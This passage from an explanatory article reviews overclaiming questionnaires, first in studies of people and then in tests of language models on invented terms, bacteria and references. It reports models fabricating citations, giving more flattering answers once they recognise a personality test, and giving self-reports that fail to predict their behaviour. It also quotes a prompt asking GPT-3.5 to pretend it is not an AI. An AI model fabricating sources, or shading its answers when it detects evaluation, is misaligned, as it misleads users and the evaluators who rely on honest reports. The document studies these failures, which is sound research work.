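| Most advantaged quarter above least advantaged | Almost 0.3 in New Zealand; about 0.15 or less in England, Canada, Ireland and Northern Ireland |
| Immigrants above native-born pupils | 0.3 to 0.4 in New Zealand and Northern Ireland; none in the United States |
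| United States and Canada above Scotland | About 0.4 |

These are modest differences between large, overlapping groups, and the scoring method affects their size more than their direction. *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same pupils, used a different statistical model and scaled the score within each country. It found a gap between boys and girls of 0.4 to 0.5 in England, Ireland, Scotland and Wales, and a gap between rich and poor pupils of more than 0.6 in New Zealand.

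The pupils who overclaimed most were also more confident. About two thirds of the top quarter said they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40 percent of the bottom quarter. On a scale of confidence in eight such tasks, the top quarter still scored more than 0.4 standard deviations higher after the researchers adjusted for test results, background and school. Among pupils of equal measured ability, those who felt more able claimed more invented terms, much as Atir and colleagues would predict.

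Other results are harder to interpret because the score uses only the pupils' ratings of the three foils and excludes their ratings of the 13 real terms. This makes it closer to a false-alarm rate than to a criterion. The comparisons between groups also do not control for mathematical knowledge. If advantaged pupils have met more mathematics, "declarative fraction" may seem more familiar to them. The gap between rich and poor would then partly reflect false recognition.

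"Proper number" is also a weak foil. Pupils in the middle half of the distribution often claimed to know it while rejecting the other two foils. Jerrim and colleagues suggest that some of these pupils misread it, and it does resemble the real term "proper fraction". The researchers therefore trust only the comparison between the top and bottom quarters.

The researchers also tested whether the high scorers were careless or wanted to look good. They concluded that neither explanation fitted, because overclaiming was unrelated to the effort pupils said they had put into the test (a correlation of 0.01) or to how often they admitted missing school. But both checks rely on the pupils' own reports, and a pupil who ticks boxes at random will not report effort accurately. The other results are also consistent with a tendency to give flattering answers. Among the quarter of pupils who overclaimed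 most, only 29 percent said that they give up easily, against 47 percent of the quarter who overclaimed least, and more said that things were ideal at their school. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the overclaimers' responses as more socially desirable.

The two research teams also draw different conclusions about character from their findings. In Inverse's *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?*, Nikki Shure argues that the pupils had no clear reason to pretend, since the survey was anonymous and their answers had no consequences, and sees a "disregard for the truth". The word "bullshitters" in the 2019 title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for people who do not care whether what they say is true. But the lack of a motive to pretend is just as good a reason to think the pupils were honestly mistaken. Their ratings cannot show which explanation is right,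 because a pupil who misremembers and a pupil who doesn't care can tick the same box.

### Failed replications

In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Steven Ludeke and Guido Makransky made the most direct challenge to the bias score. Like the first of the 2003 studies, theirs compared people's descriptions of their own personality and intelligence with peers' opinions and a cognitive ability test. In the 2003 study, bias predicted how much people overrated themselves on both, but among Ludeke and Makransky's 704 adults from the general community, it did not predict overrating in either area. It was also unrelated to self-deceptive enhancement.

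Bias did predict careless responding, consistently and sometimes strongly, as you would expect, because someone who doesn't read the items will claim some of the invented ones. If carelessness were merely obscuring a good measure of exaggeration, the expected links should have appeared once the researchers controlled for it statistically, but they improved only minimally.

The reported link between narcissism and overclaiming has weakened but not disappeared. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* reports a modest association for one of the questionnaire's bias indices. *The narcissism-overclaiming link revisited* (2017) tested the link in an online sample of 1,658 people and found a correlation of .12, according to Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*. At that size, narcissism accounts for between 1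 and 2 percent of the differences in overclaiming. The 2003 coefficient was .35, but it also adjusted for accuracy.

Keller and colleagues gave 168 people at the University of Konstanz a list of real and invented mathematical concepts, and found no link between overclaiming and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. This adds little evidence against a link with narcissism, because a sample of 168 would detect a true correlation of .12 only about a third of the time. People who were more confident of solving mathematical problems did overclaim more. Confidence in the subject also predicted false claims in the PISA data and in Atir and colleagues' studies, although the items and kinds of participants differed across all three.

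Research on children also provides little support for self-enhancement as an explanation. In a 2022 study summarised by Jerrim and colleagues, Goecke and colleagues tested 897 children in Germany and found no strong evidence that overclaiming is related to honesty-humility, cognitive ability or creative activity. They recommended studying overclaiming as a matter of metacognition, meaning how well people judge their own knowledge.

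### When a false claim can win a job

Supporters of the technique reply that most of the failed replications gave people no reason to exaggerate. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, argue that foil claims indicate faking when the respondent wants something the test can bring, such as a job, and knowledge of the items seems useful for getting it.

Dunlop and colleagues use the relevance of the claimed knowledge to explain why two earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. In both, participants rated their familiarity with academic terms as part of a made-up application. Bing and colleagues' participants applied for a university place, and those who overclaimed tended to fake. Feeney and Goffin's applied for a retail job, where academic knowledge is of little use, and the study found hardly any connection between overclaiming and faking.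 Since the two experiments may also have differed in other ways, Dunlop and colleagues tested their explanation in three studies of their own.

The first study involved 519 people who were applying to become firefighters. Applicants who claimed more knowledge on a questionnaire tailored to the job also scored higher on other indicators of faking, including a scale that counts improbable virtues and the number of extreme answers in a personality test. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each indicator is flawed, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, people who really are unusually well behaved also score high on the scale of virtues.

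The other two studies compared the same people under different conditions, which is stronger evidence. In one, 252 participants answered both honestly and as if they were applying for a job. Pretending to apply increased their overclaiming more on a job-relevant questionnaire than on an irrelevant one. In the other, 259 participants overclaimed more when they believed the questionnaire would decide who was selected than when it was for research. Those who overclaimed during the selection were also more likely to break the rules afterwards.

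Dunlop and Bourdage led both this work and the 2017 studies that found no link to honesty-humility, and the results are consistent. Claiming to know a foil when nothing is at stake is weak evidence about a person's honesty. When people are competing for a job and the foils concern that job, some of the claims are deliberate, and they help somewhat in predicting how a person will behave later.

### Three scores with the same name

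Part of the disagreement may come from differences in scoring. Dunlop and colleagues note that some researchers use the criterion while others use the false-alarm rate or something derived from it. Lechuga and Jones (2024), in *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, instead counted a low d′ as high overclaiming. They gave people a list of real and invented biblical figures and events, such as "Cain and Abel" and "The Journey of Aruk".

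This reverses the logic of the technique, because d′ measures knowledge. Someone who claims 10 percent of the real items and 10 percent of the foils has a d′ of 0, and would count as an extreme overclaimer despite claiming very little. In the two studies, d′ correlated at −.22 and −.16 with violence towards a partner. Lechuga and Jones attribute this to people who claim nonexistent religious concepts, but it could also be that the more violent participants knew less about the Bible. Reporting the false-alarm rate or c alongside d′ would help to distinguish between these explanations.

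Who claims to know nonexistent items also depends on the type of question. *Complementary Indicators of Knowledge Purporting and Their Validity* compared an ordinary questionnaire of real and invented items with two other tests in 301 people. One used questions about made-up historical events and recorded whether people responded as if the events were real. The other measured the gap between how much people said they knew and how much they could tell. If all three tests measured one general tendency to pretend to knowledge, the same people should have scored high on each, but the agreement was only modest. The tests also related differently to other characteristics of the participants. A person who ticks an invented name in a list will not necessarily answer a question about an invented battle, so neither test can replace the other.

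### What follows from a claimed foil

The best-supported inference about someone who claims to know "plates of parallax" in an anonymous survey is that they probably think they know more about physics than most people do. This link between confidence and false claims appeared in several subject areas and persisted when people were warned that some items were made up. Making people feel more expert also increased their false claims. However, these findings are averages, and someone who claims to know a single nonexistent item may have misread it.

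Researchers disagree about whether people who claim to know nonexistent items also exaggerate their merits in general. The evidence that they do comes mainly from the 2003 studies of students, and the larger 2016 study of adults did not reproduce the comparisons with outside criteria that made that evidence convincing. There is even less evidence that these people are being dishonest, except when they had something to gain from the claim.

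## Giving the human questionnaire to GPT-3.5

In June 2023 Ann Speed, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the Over-Claiming Questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. She describes the trial in *Assessing the nature of large language models*. She hoped the questionnaire would measure the model's tendency to hallucinate, or state false information as if it were true. GPT-3.5 scored perfectly twice, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because she thought it clearly could not detect hallucination. No later study appears to have given the questionnaire to a language model.

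### Two sessions, one day apart

To find out whether GPT-3.5 had anything like a stable human personality, Speed gave it a set of psychological tests and repeated them over about six weeks. The first two sessions were on 1 and 2 June. Sandia's policies prohibited using its computers to interact with language models, so she typed each item into the chat interface on a personal iPad and recorded the answers on another machine. A full session took more than three hours.

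OpenAI's models kept telling users that they were AI and had no opinions or feelings, which interfered with the personality tests. Speed therefore started by telling GPT-3.5, "I need you to pretend you are not an AI model." After it agreed, she gave it the same or nearly the same instructions a person would get. She could not tell how it was pretending. When she asked, it sometimes replied that it had created a persona with positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would. She lists the Over-Claiming Questionnaire among the personality tests, so she presumably made the same request for it.

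Speed reports only that the score was perfect both times. She does not give the ratings for individual items, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ or c, or say whether she used all 150 items or a shorter version. She also spells one foil "choraline", where the original has "cholarine". If she typed it that way, GPT-3.5 was given a different foil.

A "perfect" score could mean that GPT-3.5 claimed none of the foils, or that it also claimed all the real items. Under the first meaning, a model that answered "never heard of it" to everything would also be perfect. Under the second, the full questionnaire with the log-linear correction gives a d′ of 4.78 and a c of −0.25. This c is negative because the correction changes the rate for the 30 foils more than the rate for the 120 real items, not because the model is biased toward claiming knowledge.

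Even with 30 correct rejections, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9.5 percent. The second session presumably used the same foils, so it does little to narrow that range.

### Does a perfect score rule the questionnaire out?

The best evidence for Speed's conclusion comes from her other tests, in which GPT-3.5 did make things up. In one type of word puzzle, it had to find a word that combines with three others. Given "river", "note" and "account", the model correctly answered "bank", but justified it with "notebook". On 10 July it made 10 errors of this kind in 22 puzzles. In a logic problem about three playing cards, it insisted that none was a queen, although the problem mentioned one.

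However, these are mistakes about words and facts in the prompt, and we would not expect a familiarity questionnaire to predict them. A fairer test would ask GPT-3.5 to write about the foils themselves. If it rated "ultra-lipid" as unknown and then, in a new conversation, wrote a confident paragraph about the uses of ultra-lipids, that would show that the questionnaire misses hallucinations even about its own items. Speed does not report trying this.

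She found a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is too easy to separate good performers from very good ones. This list was too easy for GPT-3.5 under these conditions. Because the score never varied, her result cannot show whether false claims of familiarity are related to hallucination.

The foils may have been too easy for GPT-3.5 because they were designed for students. GPT-3.5 had probably read far more about chlorine than most students have, so "cholarine" was less likely to mislead it. Atir and colleagues' finding that real expertise protects people from overclaiming is consistent with this explanation.

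The persona could also have affected the answers, although GPT-3.5 was clearly not imitating an average student, who would have claimed to know seven or eight of the 30 foils. It may have been playing someone well read and honest. A second run without the request to pretend would have helped to show whether the persona made a difference. The original procedure soon became hard to repeat, because by 28 July GPT-3.5 had begun refusing to pretend, citing ethical considerations.

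A question about whether something exists may also be easier than one that assumes it does, such as a request to explain ultra-lipids. Later benchmarks measured how much this difference matters.

### Familiarity ratings that do catch false claims

The closest later experiment comes from microbiology. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented bacteria. The models could answer "limited", "moderate", "extensive" or "NA", and the prompt told them to choose NA if the name was not a real species. The names came in four groups of 50:

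- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"
- invented Latin names, such as "Solispira lumina"
- a real genus with an invented second word, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
- an invented genus with a real second word, such as "Temporibacter coli"

Overall, the models claimed some knowledge in 33.6 percent of their answers. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. A direct question about familiarity can therefore expose false claims, contrary to what Speed's result suggested. It works less well for comparing the best models, because they rejected nearly all the invented names. GPT-5 rejected 97.5 percent and Grok 4 rejected 96 percent.

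The prompt mattered most for weak models. Llama 3 8B claimed to know 98 percent of the names when the prompt did not offer NA, and 97.5 percent when a short prompt did. A longer prompt that defined each level of knowledge in detail reduced this to 74 percent. Larger models such as GPT-4 made false claims about at most 1.5 percent of the names with any of the three prompts.

The rate of false claims also depends on the cutoff, as it did with the seven grades of the 2003 questionnaire. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a companion web page by Münch, Safaei and colleagues, also gives the rates without the "limited" answers. Leaving those out lowers the weakest models' rate of false claims from 92 percent of the names to roughly 65 percent.

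Münch and colleagues also had 22 of the models rate 3,884 real species. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered NA about twice as often as other models, so their good results on the invented names may partly reflect a general tendency to answer NA. GPT-4o mini reported extensive knowledge of 1,391 real species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. Its ratings also correlated less strongly with the number of Google results for each species (0.36, against 0.70 for GPT-4). Combining the ratings of real and invented species would give a d′ and a c for each of the 22 models.

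### Had GPT-3.5 seen the answers?

A model may do well on a published test because the test was in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Speed thought this was not a major concern, since many of her tests are hard to find. She had also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they had seen certain puzzles before, and found no relationship between their answers and how well they solved the puzzles. But that check relies on the models' claims of familiarity, which the Over-Claiming Questionnaire is supposed to test.

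Even if GPT-3.5 had memorised the page in the 2003 paper that identifies three foils, it would still have had to reject the other 27 foils in the full version without that help. A complete copy of the full version in the training data could explain the whole score, but outsiders cannot check whether the data included one.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models knew four other questionnaires. These covered the Big Five personality traits, personal values, moral beliefs, and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The models had five tasks:

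| Task | How the researchers scored it | Average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Character edits needed, divided by the average item length (0 is an exact copy) | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| Supply an item's missing key word | Share correct | 41% | 79% |
| Name the trait an item measures | F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
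| State how many points each answer earns | Average error in points | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Pick the answer that earns a requested score | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues interpret these results as strong contamination, but some tasks support that conclusion better than others. The models almost never reproduced the items exactly, partly because some paraphrased them or refused on copyright grounds. They did best at naming traits, but this hardly requires having seen the questionnaire, since anyone who understands English can work out that "someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion. Filling in missing words is better evidence, especially GPT-5's score of 79 percent, although a comparison with people who had never read the questionnaires would show how many of the words can be guessed.

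Contamination also varies with the language of the test. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could recall questionnaire items in Lithuanian. The high-recall rate was at most 4.7 percent, and it was zero for 22 models. Recall was unrelated to how well the models simulated human survey answers. The English versions could still have been in the models' training data.

The missing-word task would suit the Over-Claiming Questionnaire particularly well. "Parallax" does not normally follow "plates of" in English, so a model that supplied it would very probably have seen the questionnaire or a paper about it.

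### Giving the answer that looks best

Models can also change their answers when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. The more questions a prompt contained, the more favourably the models described themselves, for example as more agreeable and less neurotic. Going from one question to ten moved GPT-4's scores by an average of 1.06 standard deviations of human scores, and GPT-3.5's by 0.48.

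The likely reason is that several questions together reveal the purpose of the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified a personality survey from five of its questions more than 90 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, a single question produced a similar shift. A habit of agreeing with statements explains only part of the effect. Reversing the wording of every item, so that agreement became the less flattering answer, cut GPT-4's shift by about half.

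The best-looking answer is less obvious on a familiarity test. A respondent can try to seem clever by claiming to know every item, or honest by admitting to not knowing some of them. A model that recognises an overclaiming test can look good more simply, by rejecting anything that resembles a foil. Its score might then be a poor guide to how it treats an invented name in an ordinary request. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias is weaker for less widely known questionnaires, which may include this one.

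Speed's results are consistent with GPT-3.5 giving answers that would make it look good. On another questionnaire, it scored above the human average for impression management and below it for self-deception. In the 2003 studies, people with high self-deception scores overclaimed more, while those with high impression-management scores overclaimed slightly less. One might therefore expect GPT-3.5's scores from a person who claims to know few foils, though the scales may not measure the same things in a model.

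### What models report and what they do

A familiarity rating is useful mainly if it predicts what a model will do when someone asks about the item. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested whether 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires predicted their behaviour. One task measured honesty. The model answered a factual question in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, then saw its answer and rated its confidence again. An honest model's confidence should match its accuracy, and the two ratings should agree.

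Half of the questions included synthetic entities and presupposed that they exist. The first prompt did not offer "I don't know" as a response, so a model could admit ignorance only through low confidence. The main results combine both halves of the task, without a separate rate of false claims about the synthetic entities.

Across all the tasks, only about 24 percent of the links between personality scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction expected from research on people, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Personas changed the models' self-reports much more than their behaviour. For example, telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. Speed's request to pretend could likewise have changed GPT-3.5's ratings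 without changing what it would have written about a foil.

A follow-up study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), suggests that the broad personality questions were part of the problem. It instead asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards each specific task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, attitudes to honesty correlated with behaviour at .67 on average, while the Big Five traits had almost no predictive value. The correlation varied widely between models, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was −.73, so its reports tended to predict the opposite of its behaviour.

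This is somewhat encouraging for familiarity ratings, which are very specific self-reports. However, an answer still visible in the conversation can influence what the model does next. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the questions from the task, the connection between answers and behavior remained for honesty but collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's opinion. To test whether a rating of "never heard of it" predicts a refusal to invent content, a tester should therefore ask for the rating and the content in separate conversations.

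### Screening the answers first

Some psychological tests contain validity scales, which detect careless or distorted answers before anyone interprets the results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the idea to models' reports about their own knowledge. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

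The next step was to check for suspicious patterns using six indices. The first two measure how often a model keeps its wrong answers and how often it bets on them. The next two measure how often it withdraws correct answers and how often it withdraws answers to questions where at least 85 percent of models kept theirs. The fifth shows whether it withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the sixth shows whether it makes nearly the same choice every time.

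DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed the screening. None of the four showed a significant positive correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct. Among the 16 models that passed, the correlation was weak, averaging .18, and was significant for 14.

A kept answer is a claim to know something, so these data can also give a d′ and a c. A hit is a correct answer that the model keeps, and a false alarm is a wrong one that it keeps. The values below follow from Cacioli's published rates:

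| Model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5% | 50.9% | 0.91 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 87.9% | 0.84 | −1.59 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 99.1% | 97.4% | 0.42 | −2.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 92.2% | −3.03 | +0.09 |

Cacioli describes Haiku as the best of the three Anthropic models at monitoring its own answers, because the gap between its two rates is the largest. By d′, however, Haiku and Opus are almost equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the difference is that Opus is much more likely to keep an answer. This comparison assumes bell curves of equal width, which Cacioli's earlier study did not find. DeepSeek-R1's negative d′ means that it kept wrong answers more often than right ones. It also withdrew and bet on the same answer in 32.6 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.6 percent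 for any other model, so it may have misunderstood the options.

The screening can miss uninformative answers. Cacioli tested it on simulated respondents, including one that kept 80 percent of its answers at random. This respondent passed, although its choices didn't depend on which answers were right. Its d′ of about 0 would have revealed the problem.

The timing of the question also matters. In one part of the test, models had to choose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent validity profiles before and after answering, and several that withdrew many of their wrong answers afterwards showed no such caution before answering. A familiarity rating also comes before the model has written anything about the item, so it may miss doubts the model would express after seeing its own answer.

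## Asking models about references they invented

A model can make up a reference without claiming to know it. It may have produced a likely title because someone asked for five references, and it might deny that the paper exists if asked about it in a new conversation. Asking that follow-up question uses the invented reference as a foil. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested six models this way, using titles that each model had invented.

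### Producing a reference and claiming to know one

Models invent references mainly when asked for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields. Depending on the model, 11.4 to 56.8 percent of the references matched no record in any of three databases. Naser also gave the models the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference, although the program that looked for references applied a stricter rule to these answers. Every model invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work.

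These percentages are hallucination rates, which differ from false-alarm rates because the model chooses which references to give. A model that lists two famous textbooks and stops will have a low rate whether or not it would recognise a fake. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in Naser's study and gave 3,555 references, while Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952 to the same prompts. Some of GPT-5-mini's advantage may therefore come from giving fewer references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) lists rates from 18 to 95 percent in earlier studies, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

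### Does it exist, and who wrote it?

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A program then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if the search returned no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing labels on at least 99.

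By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 percent and GPT-3 73.6 percent. The three Llama 2 models invented between 66.2 and 76.7 percent. All six models are now obsolete, but in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five models released that year still fabricated a reference in 35.3 percent of responses.

Agrawal and colleagues then asked each model about the titles it had generated, real and invented, in two ways. The direct way was to ask whether the reference exists, using three wordings. The first was only the question itself, the second mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also included the other titles from the same list. They added this context because some models are strongly biased in how they answer the plain version and may presume that a title is real.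 Each model answered ten times, and a title's score was the share of answers containing "yes".

The indirect question asked who wrote the work, which presupposes that it exists. Each model answered three times, then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100 percent. The score was the average overlap, and any answer that was not a list of authors counted as no overlap.

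The author question tests whether a model names the same people each time it is asked who wrote a paper. Each answer came from a new conversation, so the model could not copy its earlier list. If a paper appeared many times in the training data, its true authors are by far the most likely names to follow its title, and repeated answers will agree. If the title is invented, the model picks from many researchers who would suit the topic, and the randomness in its word choice leads to different names each time. Three matching author lists are therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than three answers of "yes", which a general tendency to agree could produce.

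Agrawal and colleagues summarised the results with the AUC, the area under the curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates. This is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.887 with the plain direct question and 0.878 with the author question. If the scores for real and invented titles form bell curves of equal width, these correspond to d′ values of about 1.71 and 1.65, slightly below Models A and B in the imaginary test of 200 titles. The author question did better than the direct one for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Averaging the two kinds of score worked best for every model, though no method worked well for the smallest Llama.

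Agrawal and colleagues concluded that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since a model that can often identify its invented references afterwards must contain some of the information needed to avoid them. The result supports this for GPT-4. However, the AUC covers every possible cutoff, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's criterion, or how readily it claims that its inventions exist. It shows only that GPT-4 answers yes less often for invented titles than for real ones.

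The real titles in this test are also easier than in an ordinary one, because the model could name them from memory and many are well-known textbooks. A tester who picked real papers from a library catalogue would probably find more misses.

### When author lists mislead

An invented title can resemble a real one so closely that the model credits it to the real one's authors. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, appeared as an author in two of the three answers about another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*. "Cholarine" posed a similar problem for students.

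The opposite error, mistaking a real reference for an invention, can occur when a model recognises a title but has not retained the authors. In the random samples of 30 Bing-found titles that Agrawal and colleagues printed, eight of ChatGPT's titles and two of GPT-4's scored zero on the author question. Newer models can have the same problem. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at producing references to real papers, but named the correct authors less than half as often. If Sonnet's wrong names vary from one answer to the next, an author check would mistake many of its real references for inventions.

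The search engine caused a few of the apparent errors. Bing found nothing for *Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy*, but a manual search found a work with exactly that title. *Quantum entanglement for secure communication* was counted as real because Bing returned a similarly worded news headline.

### The direct question in 2026

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, put a version of the direct question to newer models. Their benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are real, and the models had to judge whether each entry was valid without looking anything up. If we treat "valid" as a claim that the reference exists, the published rates for one set of 1,119 entries give a d′ and a c:

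| Model | Real entries accepted | False entries accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.6% | 9.4% | 2.34 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 52.4% | 1.58 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 23.3% | 1.47 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.9% | 16.3% | 1.21 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.8% | 8.9% | 0.82 | +0.94 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted slightly fewer false entries than Claude Opus 4.7, but only because it also rejected most of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were about equally good at telling real entries from false ones, but Gemini accepted far more of both.

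Letting GPT-5.1 search three databases raised its d′ to 1.89 and made it more cautious (c = +0.89). Kim and colleagues explain that models with tools tended to reject an entry as soon as one search found nothing.

Many of the false entries describe real papers with a swapped author list, the wrong conference or a bad identifier. A model that accepts one of these may know the paper well, so the false-entry column is not purely a false-alarm rate for nonexistent works. Kim and colleagues found that changing how these entries are counted changes the ranking of the systems.

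### Citation counts and accuracy

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested whether a model cites famous papers more accurately. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computing topics, and Niimi looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. A fully correct reference scored 2, a real paper with some wrong details scored 1, and an invented one scored 0. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and those below it averaged 0.725.

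That comparison is partly circular. The reported statistics imply that it included all 100 records, and nonexistent papers have no citations, so the 19 invented ones presumably fell into the low group. If they did, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.16, not far below the other group's average.

The 81 real papers alone give better evidence. The more citations a paper had, the more closely GPT-4.1's version matched the true details. The logarithm of the citation count had a correlation of .75 with a measure of textual similarity, and above roughly 1,000 citations the match was almost word for word. Niimi uses the citation count as a proxy for how often a paper's details appear in the training data.

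The 19 invented references are weak evidence of whether GPT-4.1 would claim to know them. The prompt required five papers in a fixed format with no explanation. The model could leave a field blank if unsure, but it could not answer that it knew only three papers. The lesson for an overclaiming test is that the real items should cover a wide range of citation counts.

### Invented references in published papers

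Some invented references end up in print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold mainly papers that have not been peer reviewed, and PubMed Central holds journal articles.

A program extracted the title of each reference and searched two large databases for similar titles, finding matches for 95.1 percent. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources such as web pages. They also repaired badly extracted titles. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54 percent that were still unmatched.

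A title that remains unmatched after these checks may still be a misprint or an obscure real work, as some were long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate that these archives gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports the view that language models caused much of the rise.

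Zhao and colleagues measured how people use models, so their rates do not describe any particular model's tendencies. If twice as many authors began to ask chatbots for references, the rate could double without any change in the chatbots. The audit misses invented references that authors check and delete, which is why the researchers regard experiments on models alone as a likely upper bound. It also does not show which model an author used, what the prompt was, or whether a second question would have produced an admission that the paper did not exist.

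A search engine may list an invented foil as if it were real. According to the audit, a growing number of nonexistent works have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. The audit accepted a title as real if several papers appeared to cite it, so it could have counted a widely copied invention as real. Such an invention could also stop working as a foil for later models, as with the invented disease bixonimania.

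### Foils that models write themselves

References that a model invented should be difficult foils for it. It produced them because they fit the patterns in its training data, and many of them recombine real titles. For example, GPT-4 invented *Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing*, which closely resembles a real title about grid computing. A tester can easily collect hundreds of these foils in any field.

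Asking each model about references it invented means that each takes a different test. A weak model may invent clumsy titles that are easy to reject, and a strong one may invent convincing titles, so their d′ values are not comparable. Models also rarely invent the same reference. When three or more of Naser's models gave the same one, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. Pooling the inventions of several models and asking every model about the whole list would give them all the same test, but it works only if models are also likely to accept references that other models invented.

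In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) told 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects, and to mark one of the four options as correct. For half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its concept. All 13 models then answered the questions in new conversations, without seeing the paragraphs.

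The models answered 89 percent of the questions written without a paragraph and 98 percent of those written with one. They picked the option that the question's author had marked as correct 54 percent and 86 percent of the time, respectively, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues think that overlapping training data is the main reason. Simple clues, such as the marked answer often being the longest, explain only some of the agreement.

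These questions presuppose that the concept exists, and the prompt asked for one of the four letters. When Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option stating that the concept does not exist, the models chose it for 59 percent of the first kind of question and 28 percent of the second. They also showed the models the invented paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models answered no 55 percent of the time on average, but the rate was 80 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7 percent for GPT-3.5. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 had made no errors on the human questionnaire, which suggests that a fluent explanation is much harder to reject than a name alone.

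The results for each pair of models also show that models were no more easily fooled by their own inventions than by those of other models. Averaged across the 13 models, the answering rate on questions written without a paragraph was 89 percent, both for a model's own questions and for all questions. Models recognised their own paragraphs as fictional about 60 percent of the time, slightly more than the overall 55 percent. This may not hold for invented references, because Zhou and colleagues told the models to make things up, while the titles in the 2023 study were mistakes that the models made when asked for real works.

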